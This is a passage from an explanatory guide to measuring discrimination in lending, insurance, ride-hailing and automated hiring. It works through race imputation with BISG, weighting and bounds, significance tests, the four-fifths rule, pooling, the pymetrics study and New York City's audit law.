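In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) also had the recommendations from automated underwriting software. Lenders run most applications through programs supplied by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA. These programs estimate the risk of default, check whether the loan meets the rules, and recommend whether to accept it. They do not use race or neighborhood. A human underwriter makes the final decision and can depart from the recommendation.

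The three Federal Reserve economists analyzed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, a gap of 9 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates. Controlling for the software's recommendation reduced the gap to 4.3 points. Adding controls for credit score, the two ratios, income, loan size, location, month and lender reduced it to 2 points. The same two steps reduced the gap between Hispanic and white applicants from 3.1 points to 2 and then to 1.

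Bhutta and colleagues also used the software's recommendations to check the regression itself. With those recommendations as the outcome and the same applicant data as controls, Black applicants were still 1.5 percentage points less likely than similar white applicants to get a favorable recommendation. Because the software doesn't use race, the researchers attribute the difference to inputs missing from their data, such as cash reserves. An outside auditor with the same data could easily have mistaken the difference for racial bias in the software.

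The regression that found the 2-point gap in lenders' decisions already controls for the software's recommendation, so it would be wrong to subtract the 1.5 points from that gap. But lenders may apply stricter standards than the software to the same unrecorded factors. To test this, Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by its tendency to deny white applicants with given characteristics. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, and the least strict had gaps near zero. The researchers infer that unrecorded risk explains at least part of the 2 points.

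That pattern could also arise because strict lenders deny more applicants of both races. For example, a lenient lender might deny 2 percent of white applicants and 3 percent of similar Black applicants, while a strict one denies 10 and 15 percent. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 5, even though both lenders deny Black applicants 1.5 times as often as white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues add that the strict lenders' loans performed better than the recorded risk factors would predict. This suggests that those lenders were screening for real risks, but it doesn't show that the risks account for the racial gap.

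Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or unverified information. Those reasons may be legitimate, or loan officers may have given minority applicants less help with the paperwork. The average also hides large differences between lenders. At least ten of the 100 lenders had an unexplained gap of 4 points or more for some minority group, and those lenders would be a good place for an investigator to start.

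### What the shrinking gap proves

These findings contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, because "nearly twice as likely" and "2 percentage points" can describe similar results. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that Black applicants were 2.9 points more likely to be denied than similar white applicants. Only 3 percent of those white applicants were denied, so Black applicants were nearly twice as likely to be denied. Bhutta and colleagues found a 2-point gap, which is smaller in relative terms because the white denial rate in their sample was 8 percent.

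Racial gaps in loan prices also shrink as controls are added. *The Rise and (Potential) Fall of Disparate Impact Lending Litigation* (2017), a chapter sympathetic to such suits, describes a 2010 expert report for borrowers suing Wells Fargo. The expert found a Black–white gap in annual loan costs of 67 basis points without controls, 26 after controlling for month and credit score, and 10 after adding dozens of other factors.

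When controls reduce a gap in denials from 9 points to 2, they account for 7 points arithmetically. This weakens the case that lenders treat Black and white applicants differently. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that disparate treatment is a much smaller problem than in the early 1990s, when a Boston study found an unexplained gap of about 8 points.

The study does not show that the 7 points are justified. If lenders had followed the race-blind software, the Black–white gap would still have been about 9 points, and a regression on all the software's inputs would have explained all of it. Bhutta and colleagues expressly leave disparate impact aside, but they note that lenders' extra requirements might be hard to justify where the government bears most of the credit risk. A plaintiff could challenge those requirements, or the weight a model gives to credit scores, without disputing any number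 in the study.

### Colorado's draft test for insurers

Colorado's insurance regulator proposed to choose the controls for all insurers, whereas mortgage researchers each choose their own. A 2021 state law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Under the law, a worse outcome for a protected group is unfair if it goes beyond what the correlation with losses and costs can reasonably support. That standard resembles a regression that controls for expected cost, but it does not specify which variables to include.

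In September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft rule that would require life insurers to test for racial gaps in approvals and premiums. An insurer would estimate each applicant's race from name and address, then use logistic regression to compare approval rates and linear regression to compare premiums per $1,000 of coverage. The permitted controls were policy type, amount of coverage, age, sex and tobacco use. If a gap was statistically significant and reached 5 percentage points in approvals or 5 percent in premiums, the insurer would have to investigate whether its outside data contributed to it.

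The list of controls leaves out medical history, which life insurers have an obvious reason to consider, so a gap could reflect differences in health. It therefore makes sense that a gap triggers more testing and not an immediate finding of discrimination. An insurer could also have a sizable disparity and still fall below the 5-point threshold. If it approves 90 percent of white applicants and 86 percent of similar Black applicants, the gap is only 4 points, but it rejects Black applicants 40 percent more often. In the two recent national mortgage studies that had credit scores, the gaps that remained between Black and white applicants were 2 and 2.7 points, which are also below the threshold.

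The testing rule was still a draft in October 2025, when the division extended a separate governance rule for these models from life insurance to auto and health insurance. The governance rule requires insurers to document how they test for unfair discrimination, but it does not specify a regression or a list of controls.

### Ride-hailing fares

Life insurers can point to death claims as a measure of cost, but for many consumer prices, no outsider knows what it cost to serve a customer. Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to publish anonymized trip records. In 2021, the computer scientists Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan studied fares by combining records of about 100 million trips with census data on the pickup and drop-off neighborhoods. Fares were higher in neighborhoods with more nonwhite residents and more poverty, and in those with younger and better-educated residents.

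The records do not include the passengers' race, so the result describes neighborhoods, not individuals. A white passenger leaving a mostly Black neighborhood pays that neighborhood's fares. The larger difficulty is deciding what to control for. Distance and time are uncontroversial controls, but a surge multiplier is debatable because it may bring more drivers to an area where they are scarce, or may only raise fares for people who have no other way to get home.

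Suppose trips from one neighborhood cost passengers $2 more than trips of the same length elsewhere. The driver gets $1.20 of this for a longer drive to the pickup, and the company keeps the remaining 80 cents. Controlling for the surge multiplier could explain all $2, while controlling for the driver's extra time would leave 80 cents for the company to justify. Chicago's public records don't show how fares are split between the driver and the company. An auditor who obtained records of driver pay could subtract it from the fares and compare what the company kept in each neighborhood, but would still have to estimate costs such as insurance.

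## Estimating disparities when group membership is not recorded

Many auditors, like the researchers who studied Chicago's ride-hailing fares, don't know the race of the people in their data. An employer in a pay case usually knows each worker's sex and race, but federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race when people apply for credit cards, car loans and other non-mortgage credit. The restriction was meant to prevent intentional discrimination, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes, but it also makes discrimination harder to measure. Hiring data have gaps too. About 60 percent of race entries were missing from the pymetrics records in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), and the absence of age data is an issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

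### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed to study differences in care. It uses census figures to give each person a probability of belonging to each racial group. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines the surname and the neighborhood:

P(group | surname, neighborhood) = P(group | surname) × P(neighborhood | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

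Suppose there are only two groups, and 60 percent of the people with an applicant's surname are white and 40 percent are Black. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighborhood rate gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 67 percent.

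A later version, BIFSG, adds first names. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the second product doubles to 2.4 and the probability that the applicant is Black rises to 80 percent.

Multiplying the figures like this assumes that surname, first name and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race. They often are not, because family members live near each other, and because Korean and Vietnamese Americans, for example, who are both counted as Asian, have different surnames and tend to live in different places. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, show that ignoring these links biases the estimates for minority groups.

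The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to examine non-mortgage lenders (CFPB 2014). The method supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, and critics questioned whether estimated race was good enough evidence for a case of that size. Colorado's draft test for life insurers would use the same kind of estimate.

### How often the estimates are right

Several Southern states ask voters their race, so researchers can check estimates of race against their answers. *LSTM+Geo with xgBoost Filtering* (Chalavadi, Pastor and Leitch, 2025) reports that adding first names raised accuracy from 82.9 to 86.8 percent in one large voter file.

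A method can be accurate overall and still mislabel many members of a minority group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used BIFSG to assign 1.85 million North Carolina voters to their most probable group. Their counts imply that 81 percent of the labels were correct, but the method labeled only 65 percent of Black voters as Black and 32 percent as white. The 74 percent accuracy that the paper reports for Black voters is the share of people labeled Black who were Black.

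In some racial and ethnic groups, women are harder to classify than men because many take their husband's surname. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested BIFSG on more than 38 million voters in six states. It correctly identified 64.8 percent of Asian men but only 55.2 percent of Asian women, and 85.8 percent of Hispanic men but 79.0 percent of Hispanic women. The North Carolina files also record some women's earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race, using the earlier name raised accuracy from 10.9 to 50.6 percent. An audit of how a lender treats Asian or Hispanic women could therefore misclassify many of them.

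Rare surnames cause further errors. The 2020 census name tables, released in April 2026, list 156,620 surnames that cover about 90 percent of the population. For people with other surnames, standard BISG uses only their neighborhood. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, found that 16 to 18 percent of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida had unlisted surnames, compared with 6 to 11 percent of white voters. They improved the estimates by training a neural network to infer race from similar names.

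### Cut-offs and weights

An auditor can use the probabilities to estimate a gap between groups in two common ways. One is to set a cut-off, such as 50 or 80 percent, and treat everyone above it as a member of the group. The other is to weight people by probability, so that someone with a 67 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighborhoods of 100 applicants each. The advantaged group makes up 70 percent of the rich neighborhood and 30 percent of the poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only each applicant's neighborhood and uses a 50 percent cut-off assigns everyone in a neighborhood to its larger group, and so reports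 a gap of 100 points. The auditor would get the correct gap of 40 points by weighting each applicant by the probability of belonging to each group.

Weighting fails when neighbors of different races get different results. Suppose East has 80 white and 20 Black applicants, and West has 20 white and 80 Black applicants. The lender approves 80 percent of white and 70 percent of Black applicants in East, and 60 and 50 percent in West. An auditor who estimates race from neighborhood alone sees only that the lender approved 78 people in East and 52 in West:

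| Method | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded race | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Cut-off at 50 percent | 78% | 52% | 26 points |
| Weighting | 72.8% | 57.2% | 15.6 points |

Weighting treats everyone in East as having the same 78 percent chance of approval, which erases the 10-point gap between neighbors. Chen and colleagues derive the general error in a group's estimated approval rate:

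weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance of membership and approval among people with the same name and address) / (group's share of applicants)

If members of a group are approved more often than other people with the same name and address, the covariance is positive and weighting underestimates the group's approval rate. If the covariance is zero for both groups, weighting gives the right gap. The error from a cut-off is harder to predict because it also depends on how approval rates vary between neighborhoods.

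Chen and colleagues checked this on about 17 million mortgage applications that recorded race, using location alone to estimate it. Cut-offs overestimated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting underestimated them. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 percent increased the overestimate and left 63 percent of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5 percent. An auditor who can choose the cut-off after seeing the results can therefore change the reported gap considerably.

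BIRDiE, a method from *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), is meant to correct the weighted estimate. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and neighborhood who are alike on the recorded controls. Married names can violate this assumption, because women who marry someone of another race may differ from other women in their group. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gender gap in party support among Asian voters. An auditor would need to check whether women who marry someone of another race also differ in their credit or insurance records.

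### When the model also uses neighborhood

Suppose an insurer charges more in certain ZIP codes, many of them mostly Black. If race is estimated partly from address, living in one of those mostly Black ZIP codes raises both a customer's price and their estimated probability of being Black. Black customers in cheaper, mostly white areas are often labeled white, and white customers in the expensive areas may be labeled Black. Both errors make the price gap between Black and white customers look larger than it is.

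Xin and colleagues found this in car insurance prices. They assigned each North Carolina voter the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The standard driver's car, driving record and credit were always the same, so a racial gap could arise only through ZIP code, age or sex. With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'.

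Labeling errors unrelated to price within each racial group would have reduced the gap to $1.71, because each estimated group mixes people of different races. The regression on estimated race instead gave $3.42. With controls for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimate was still too large, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 using self-reported race. Without controls, the estimate for Hispanic voters was slightly too low, so an auditor can't apply one correction to every group.

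Weighting would probably have worked better here. Chen and colleagues prove that it estimates the gap correctly when the decision depends only on facts already used to estimate race. Those facts include neighborhood but not age. But if a lender's model combines neighborhood with income and debts, weighting will miss any gap that income and debts cause between Black and white neighbors.

Controlling for neighborhood hides any disparity caused by charging more in mostly Black areas, as in the redlining example, and leaves names as the only way to tell groups apart. Surnames are much worse at distinguishing Black from white Americans than at distinguishing Asian or Hispanic Americans from others. The auditor should report estimates with and without this control and test both on a sample where race is known.

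### Reporting a range

Auditors who use names and addresses in place of recorded race usually can't determine the exact gap in outcomes between racial groups. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that many different gaps can fit the same data unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision, or the auditor makes further assumptions. They calculate the smallest range containing every gap that fits the data.

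In East, 20 of the 100 applicants are Black and the lender approved 78 people, who could include anywhere from 0 to 20 Black applicants. In West, 80 applicants are Black and the lender approved 52 people. At least 32 of those approved must be Black, because only 20 applicants are white. Across both areas, the lender approved between 32 and 72 of the 100 Black applicants, and the rest of the 130 approvals went to white applicants. The gap in approval rates could therefore be anywhere from 66 percentage points against Black applicants to 14 points in their favor.

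Better information about race narrows the range. If 95 percent of East were white and 95 percent of West were Black, the same approvals would imply a gap of 16 to 36 points against Black applicants. A wide range is still useful to a court because it shows how much a more precise figure depends on assumptions.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, got a narrower range by adding two assumptions. They studied how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chose about 780,000 of 148 million tax returns from 2014 for audit. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black with BIFSG. They then calculated the gap in audit rates by weighting, and again with a regression:

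audited = a + b × probability of being Black + error

Here audited is 1 or 0, and b is the estimated gap. Weighting gives the lower bound and b the upper bound if, on average:

- Black taxpayers face more audits than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits.

The same reasoning applies to rejections in the East and West example. The lender rejects Black applicants more often than their white neighbors, and it rejects both groups more often in West. Weighting gives a gap of 15.6 points. The regression gives 26 / 0.6, or about 43 points, because a 26-point difference in rejection rates goes with a 0.6 difference in the probability of being Black. The true gap is 22 points, which is between the two estimates. If the lender instead favored Black applicants over their white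 neighbors but still rejected more people in West, both estimates would be too high.

For the tax audits, weighting produced estimated audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimated a gap of 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Kallus and colleagues' method would give a range too wide to show which group was audited more often.

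The estimate depends largely on the two assumptions. Elzayn and colleagues tested them by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records with self-reported race, and both held. They got similar results in six other states. Both assumptions also held among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, and the gap was largest in that group.

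The second assumption was not clearly supported for people who didn't claim the credit. The regression estimated their gap at 0.18 points, but the true gap in the North Carolina sample was slightly larger than the regression implied. An auditor reporting such a range should therefore test the assumptions separately for each group the range covers.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) extends the bounds to other measures of a learned model, including differences between groups in its predictions for people with the same outcome. A lender could use these bounds to compare groups' approval rates among people who would have repaid, if it also solved the selective labels problem.

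### Blanks in self-reported data

Self-reported race avoids these errors for the people who answer. Mortgage lenders have to ask, but online applicants can decline (Fortune, 2024). According to NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair access to credit, about one in four home loans has no demographic data.

Missing race data doesn't necessarily bias the estimated gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. If 80 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants state their race, and within each group approved and rejected applicants are equally likely to do so, the gap among those who answer is still 15 percentage points. The smaller sample only makes the estimate less precise.

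Dropping applicants who don't state their race can hide a disparity when answering is related to the decision. Suppose the lender approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. Everyone approved states their race, but only 30 of the 40 rejected white applicants and 22 of the 55 rejected Black applicants do. The approval rate among those who answer is then 60/90 for white applicants and 45/67 for Black applicants, or about 67 percent for both, so a regression limited to them will find no gap.

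Mortgage data have shown signs of this pattern. Dietrich, in a study for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that applications from 1993 to 1999 led to loans more often when the applicant's race was recorded. Race also seemed more likely to be missing for Black and Hispanic applicants. Dietrich concluded that raw gaps in denial rates could be too small, while regression estimates used later in an investigation could be too large.

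Analysts sometimes treat "race not provided" as a separate group. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) does this with more than 37 million applications. This shows how people who didn't answer fared, but the coefficient for Black applicants still compares only applicants who reported their race. Guessing the missing answers is also risky. NCRC's researchers said that people used to assume most of those who didn't answer were white. The researchers have since concluded that this group is more diverse, and they now leave it out when calculating each race's share of loans.

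An auditor can instead calculate the gap under the most extreme assumptions about the people who left the race question blank. The lender in the example has 43 of them, all rejected applicants. The gap would be 26 points against Black applicants if all 43 were Black, and 22 points in favor of Black applicants if all 43 were white. BISG could narrow that range, and the auditor could test its accuracy on the people who did answer. But they may differ from those who didn't, so it would be better to follow up with a random sample of those who didn't. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold such data and run the comparison without showing the company anyone's race.

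## Statistical significance, size of the gap and pooling across jobs

Even with complete records of race and sex, an auditor will almost never find that two groups have exactly the same selection rate. A fair employer will sometimes hire fewer women than expected because of who happened to apply. Courts therefore consider whether a gap is too large to be due to chance, and federal guidelines add a test of whether it is large enough to matter. Both tests have problems when applied to software that makes millions of decisions for hundreds of different jobs.

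### Two or three standard deviations

The usual test for chance comes from a case about juries. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether Hidalgo County, Texas, had discriminated against Mexican Americans in choosing grand jurors. They made up 79.1 percent of the population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. Random draws would produce about 688 on average (870 × 0.791). The standard deviation measures how far such draws typically stray from that average:

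standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of people chosen and p is the group's share of the population. The standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall of 349 people is 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote in a footnote that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

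If selection is random, a difference of at least two standard deviations in either direction occurs about 5 percent of the time, and one of at least three occurs about 0.3 percent of the time. Because the calculation assumes that selection is random, it can't give the probability of that assumption, so the 5 percent is not the probability that the employer is innocent.

Three months later, the Court applied the rule to employment in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The district, outside St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. The government compared this with the city and county together, where 15.4 percent of teachers were Black. At that rate, the district would have hired about 62 Black teachers, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. The district wanted to leave out the city, which tried to keep its own teaching staff half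 Black. Without the city, the share was 5.7 percent, the expected number of Black teachers was 23, and the shortfall was about 1.7 standard deviations.

The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which labor market was the right comparison. It said that precise calculations of significance are not required, and that it had made its own only to show how much the choice of market matters. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented because he thought the government had already proved its case, pointed out that even the smaller shortfall supported its claim. A result below two standard deviations is weak evidence of discrimination, and it doesn't show that the decisions were fair.

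The 1.7 figure also depends on how many years of hiring are counted. Taken separately, the two years give shortfalls of 1.6 and 0.8 standard deviations. If the district had kept hiring Black teachers at the same rate, the shortfall would have passed two standard deviations at around 540 hires.

### The four-fifths rule

An auditor who knows who applied can compare two selection rates directly:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

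Here s₁ and s₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The result, z, is the gap between the two rates, measured in standard deviations. If the invented lender approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, z is 2.1. With the same rates but only 50 applicants in each group, z is 1.5. In a regression, the equivalent figure is the group coefficient b divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate.

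The four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines measures size instead, using the impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group). A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, the agencies' term for a substantially lower selection rate. The two tests can disagree completely, as they do for these two invented hiring tools:

| | National résumé screen | Screen for one small job |
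|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000,000 men, 1,000,000 women | 20 men, 20 women |
| Men recommended | 50.0% | 50% |
| Women recommended | 49.8% | 25% |
| Gap | 0.2 points | 25 points |
| Standard deviations | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Impact ratio | 0.996 | 0.5 |

The gap in the national screen is statistically significant, but few people would call it discrimination, even though closing it would mean recommending 2,000 more women. For the small job, the tool recommends women half as often as men, yet the gap is not statistically significant.

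A margin of error describes both cases better than the label "significant" or "not significant." At the usual 95 percent level, the national gap is between 0.06 and 0.34 points, so it is real but tiny. The gap in the small job could be anywhere from 4 points in women's favor to 54 points against them, so the auditor needs more data.

The four-fifths rule is unreliable in small samples. If a tool recommends 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75, and recommending one more woman would raise it to 1. The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates when most people pass. A tool that accepts 98 percent of men and 92 percent of women has a ratio of 0.94, but it rejects women four times as often.

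The meaning of "chance" is also less clear for software. The Texas officials could, in principle, have drawn names at random, but a scoring model that always gives the same answer to the same inputs adds no randomness. If the auditor has every application from last year, last year's gap is known exactly, and chance comes in only through who applied. A significance test then helps to show whether a similar gap would appear among next year's applicants, assuming they come from the same population.

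### Pooling stores and jobs

Pooling jobs is one way to get more data. If ten small jobs all had the same result as the one in the table, their pooled z would be 5.2.

Simply adding up applicants from different jobs can create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose a tool recommends 60 percent of all applicants for warehouse jobs and 20 percent of all applicants for office jobs. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the warehouse, and 20 men and 80 women to the office, the tool recommends 52 percent of the men and 28 percent of the women. The impact ratio is 0.54, although men and women have equal chances in each job. The remedy is to measure the gap within each job and average the results, which a regression does if it has a control for each job. (If the employer steered women toward the office jobs, the job is a tainted variable.)

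Pooling was central to *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), a suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women who worked in 3,400 stores. The plaintiffs' statistician, Richard Drogin, ran his regressions region by region. He found significant disparities between men and women and said only discrimination could explain them. Wal-Mart's expert ran regressions store by store. The Supreme Court found the regional figures insufficient because a small set of stores might account for a regional pay gap.

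An expert's choice to pool stores or test each one separately has a predictable effect on the result. In a hypothetical region of 100 stores, each store has 50 men and 50 women in hourly jobs. Women earn 30 cents an hour less on average in every store, and pay among people of the same sex has a standard deviation of $1.50. The gap in a typical store is one standard error from zero, and about 17 of the 100 stores will show a statistically significant gap. An expert who tests each store separately could truthfully testify that about 83 percent of stores had no significant disparity. If the expert pools all 100 stores, the same 30-cent gap is ten standard errors from zero.

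If women instead earn $3 less in ten of the stores and the same as men in the other 90, the pooled gap is still 30 cents and still highly significant. The store-by-store tests will flag the ten stores with a real gap and four or five others by chance, about 15 in all. Neither the regional result nor the count of significant stores distinguishes this region from the previous one. A chart of all 100 estimates would distinguish them, because ten estimates would be near $3 and the rest near zero. An auditor should publish that distribution along with the pooled figure.

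The Court also objected that Wal-Mart let local managers use their own judgment, so even if every store had a gap, the cause might differ from store to store. More data could not answer this objection. The Court noted that the company had no testing procedure or other companywide method of evaluation that could be biased. If one model scored applicants for all 3,400 stores, pooling would make much more sense, and a class action would be easier to justify. But a vendor may sell hundreds of models under one name, and a figure pooled across them describes the vendor's business as a whole rather than the model that rejected a particular applicant.

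### The pymetrics study

The best evidence on this comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, in which Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana, Kathleen Creel, Dan Jurafsky and Percy Liang examined real recommendations by the hiring vendor pymetrics. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could not veto the research.

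Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation. On average the models recommended 58 percent of applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

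Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under the federal standard.

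However, the Guidelines apply to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was at least 1.96 standard deviations. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who stated their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
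| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The last column is necessary because hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance. If Black and white applicants had equal chances everywhere, 772 comparisons would still produce about 19 significant gaps against Black applicants, though not all would also have a ratio below 0.8.

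The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance, and compares each probability with a limit that rises with its rank:

limit = 0.05 × rank / number of tests

With 772 tests, the p-value limit is about 0.00006 for the strongest result and 0.0065 for the 100th strongest. The analyst finds the lowest-ranked result that is within its limit, then accepts it and every result ranked above it. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the accepted results should be false alarms.

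Whether a court should use 136 or 82 depends on how someone chose the position. An auditor who searches 772 positions for the worst ones needs to correct for multiple tests, but a rejected applicant who sues over one job without having searched the others does not, because they have run only one test.

The 82 positions were popular, receiving 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 26 percent of that group's total. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have advanced. Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, with 17 positions flagged against women and one against men. But 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

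Grouping similar jobs hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. The average impact ratio for Black applicants to computer and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 15 of the 48 positions had adverse impact before the correction. Of the named occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had an average ratio below 0.8.

The federal standard probably inflates the counts somewhat because it always compares each group with the most selected group, and in a position with few applicants, which group that is depends partly on luck. This lowers the ratios and makes significance easier to reach. It may help explain why the position-level ratios for Black applicants average 0.84 when the pooled ratio is 0.90, and why even white applicants average 0.96. The white row of the table roughly shows how many flags can arise without a general disadvantage,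 and Black applicants have far more.

A significance test can also miss a large gap when one group has few applicants. If a model recommends 290 of 500 white applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.69, but the gap is only 1.93 standard deviations, so the position is not flagged.

### No controls for qualifications

The study compares raw selection rates and has no independent measure of the applicants' qualifications, so it can't show whether the Black applicants turned away would have done the job as well as the people recommended. Controlling for the game results would not help, because the models used them as inputs. Useful controls would need other data, such as relevant experience or later job performance.

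Bommasani and colleagues argue that the finding of adverse impact stands because the law doesn't require proof of applicants' quality at that stage. They are right about the law, but if Black applicants to a position less often held a license that the job requires, part of the gap would have a legitimate explanation. The study also lacks evidence on whether the models predicted good work and whether a less discriminatory model was available, and the later steps of a case depend on both.

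Its American legal standard doesn't fit all of the data either. More than half of the country entries are blank, and the most common city is London. Some of the flagged positions may therefore not be covered by Title VII.

The result is still a reason not to rely only on testing models before release. The games contain no obvious information about race, and pymetrics said it adjusted each model to avoid adverse impact. An outside study funded by the company confirmed this for seven models. One plausible reason for the gaps is that later applicants for a particular job differed from the people on whom the company had tested its model.

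### New York City's audit law

The bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, report pooled impact ratios without adjusting for experience, education or anything else. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

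Leaving out controls prevents an employer from making a gap disappear by choosing which controls to include. But a reader of the posted audit can't tell whether a ratio of 0.75 comes from a biased model or from a real difference in qualifications.

The city also lets a vendor supply historical data from several employers, and its sample calculation appears to merge all the data into one table. A pymetrics audit done this way would show a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants but would not show the 82 positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* recommends reporting the ratio for each position. Cities that adopt this advice should also require the number of applicants beside each ratio, or readers will mistake chance differences in jobs with few applicants for discrimination.

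Many employers may not be posting audits at all. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one.

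According to the comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. An employer that breaks the law by posting nothing looks the same from outside as one that has no AI tool. The department has promised to adopt most of the review's 13 recommendations.

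### People who apply more than once

The formula for z treats every application as a separate piece of evidence. That is wrong if the same people apply repeatedly and a model gives them the same answer each time. Suppose 1,000 people each submit four applications. The auditor has 4,000 rows of data but may have little more information than 1,000 rows would give. The standard deviation should be larger by a factor of:

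√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of applications per person, and r is the correlation between one person's results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each person has four applications and all four always get the same result, the factor is 2, and a gap that seemed to be 3 standard deviations is really 1.5. If the correlation is 0.3 instead, the gap is about 2.2 standard deviations.

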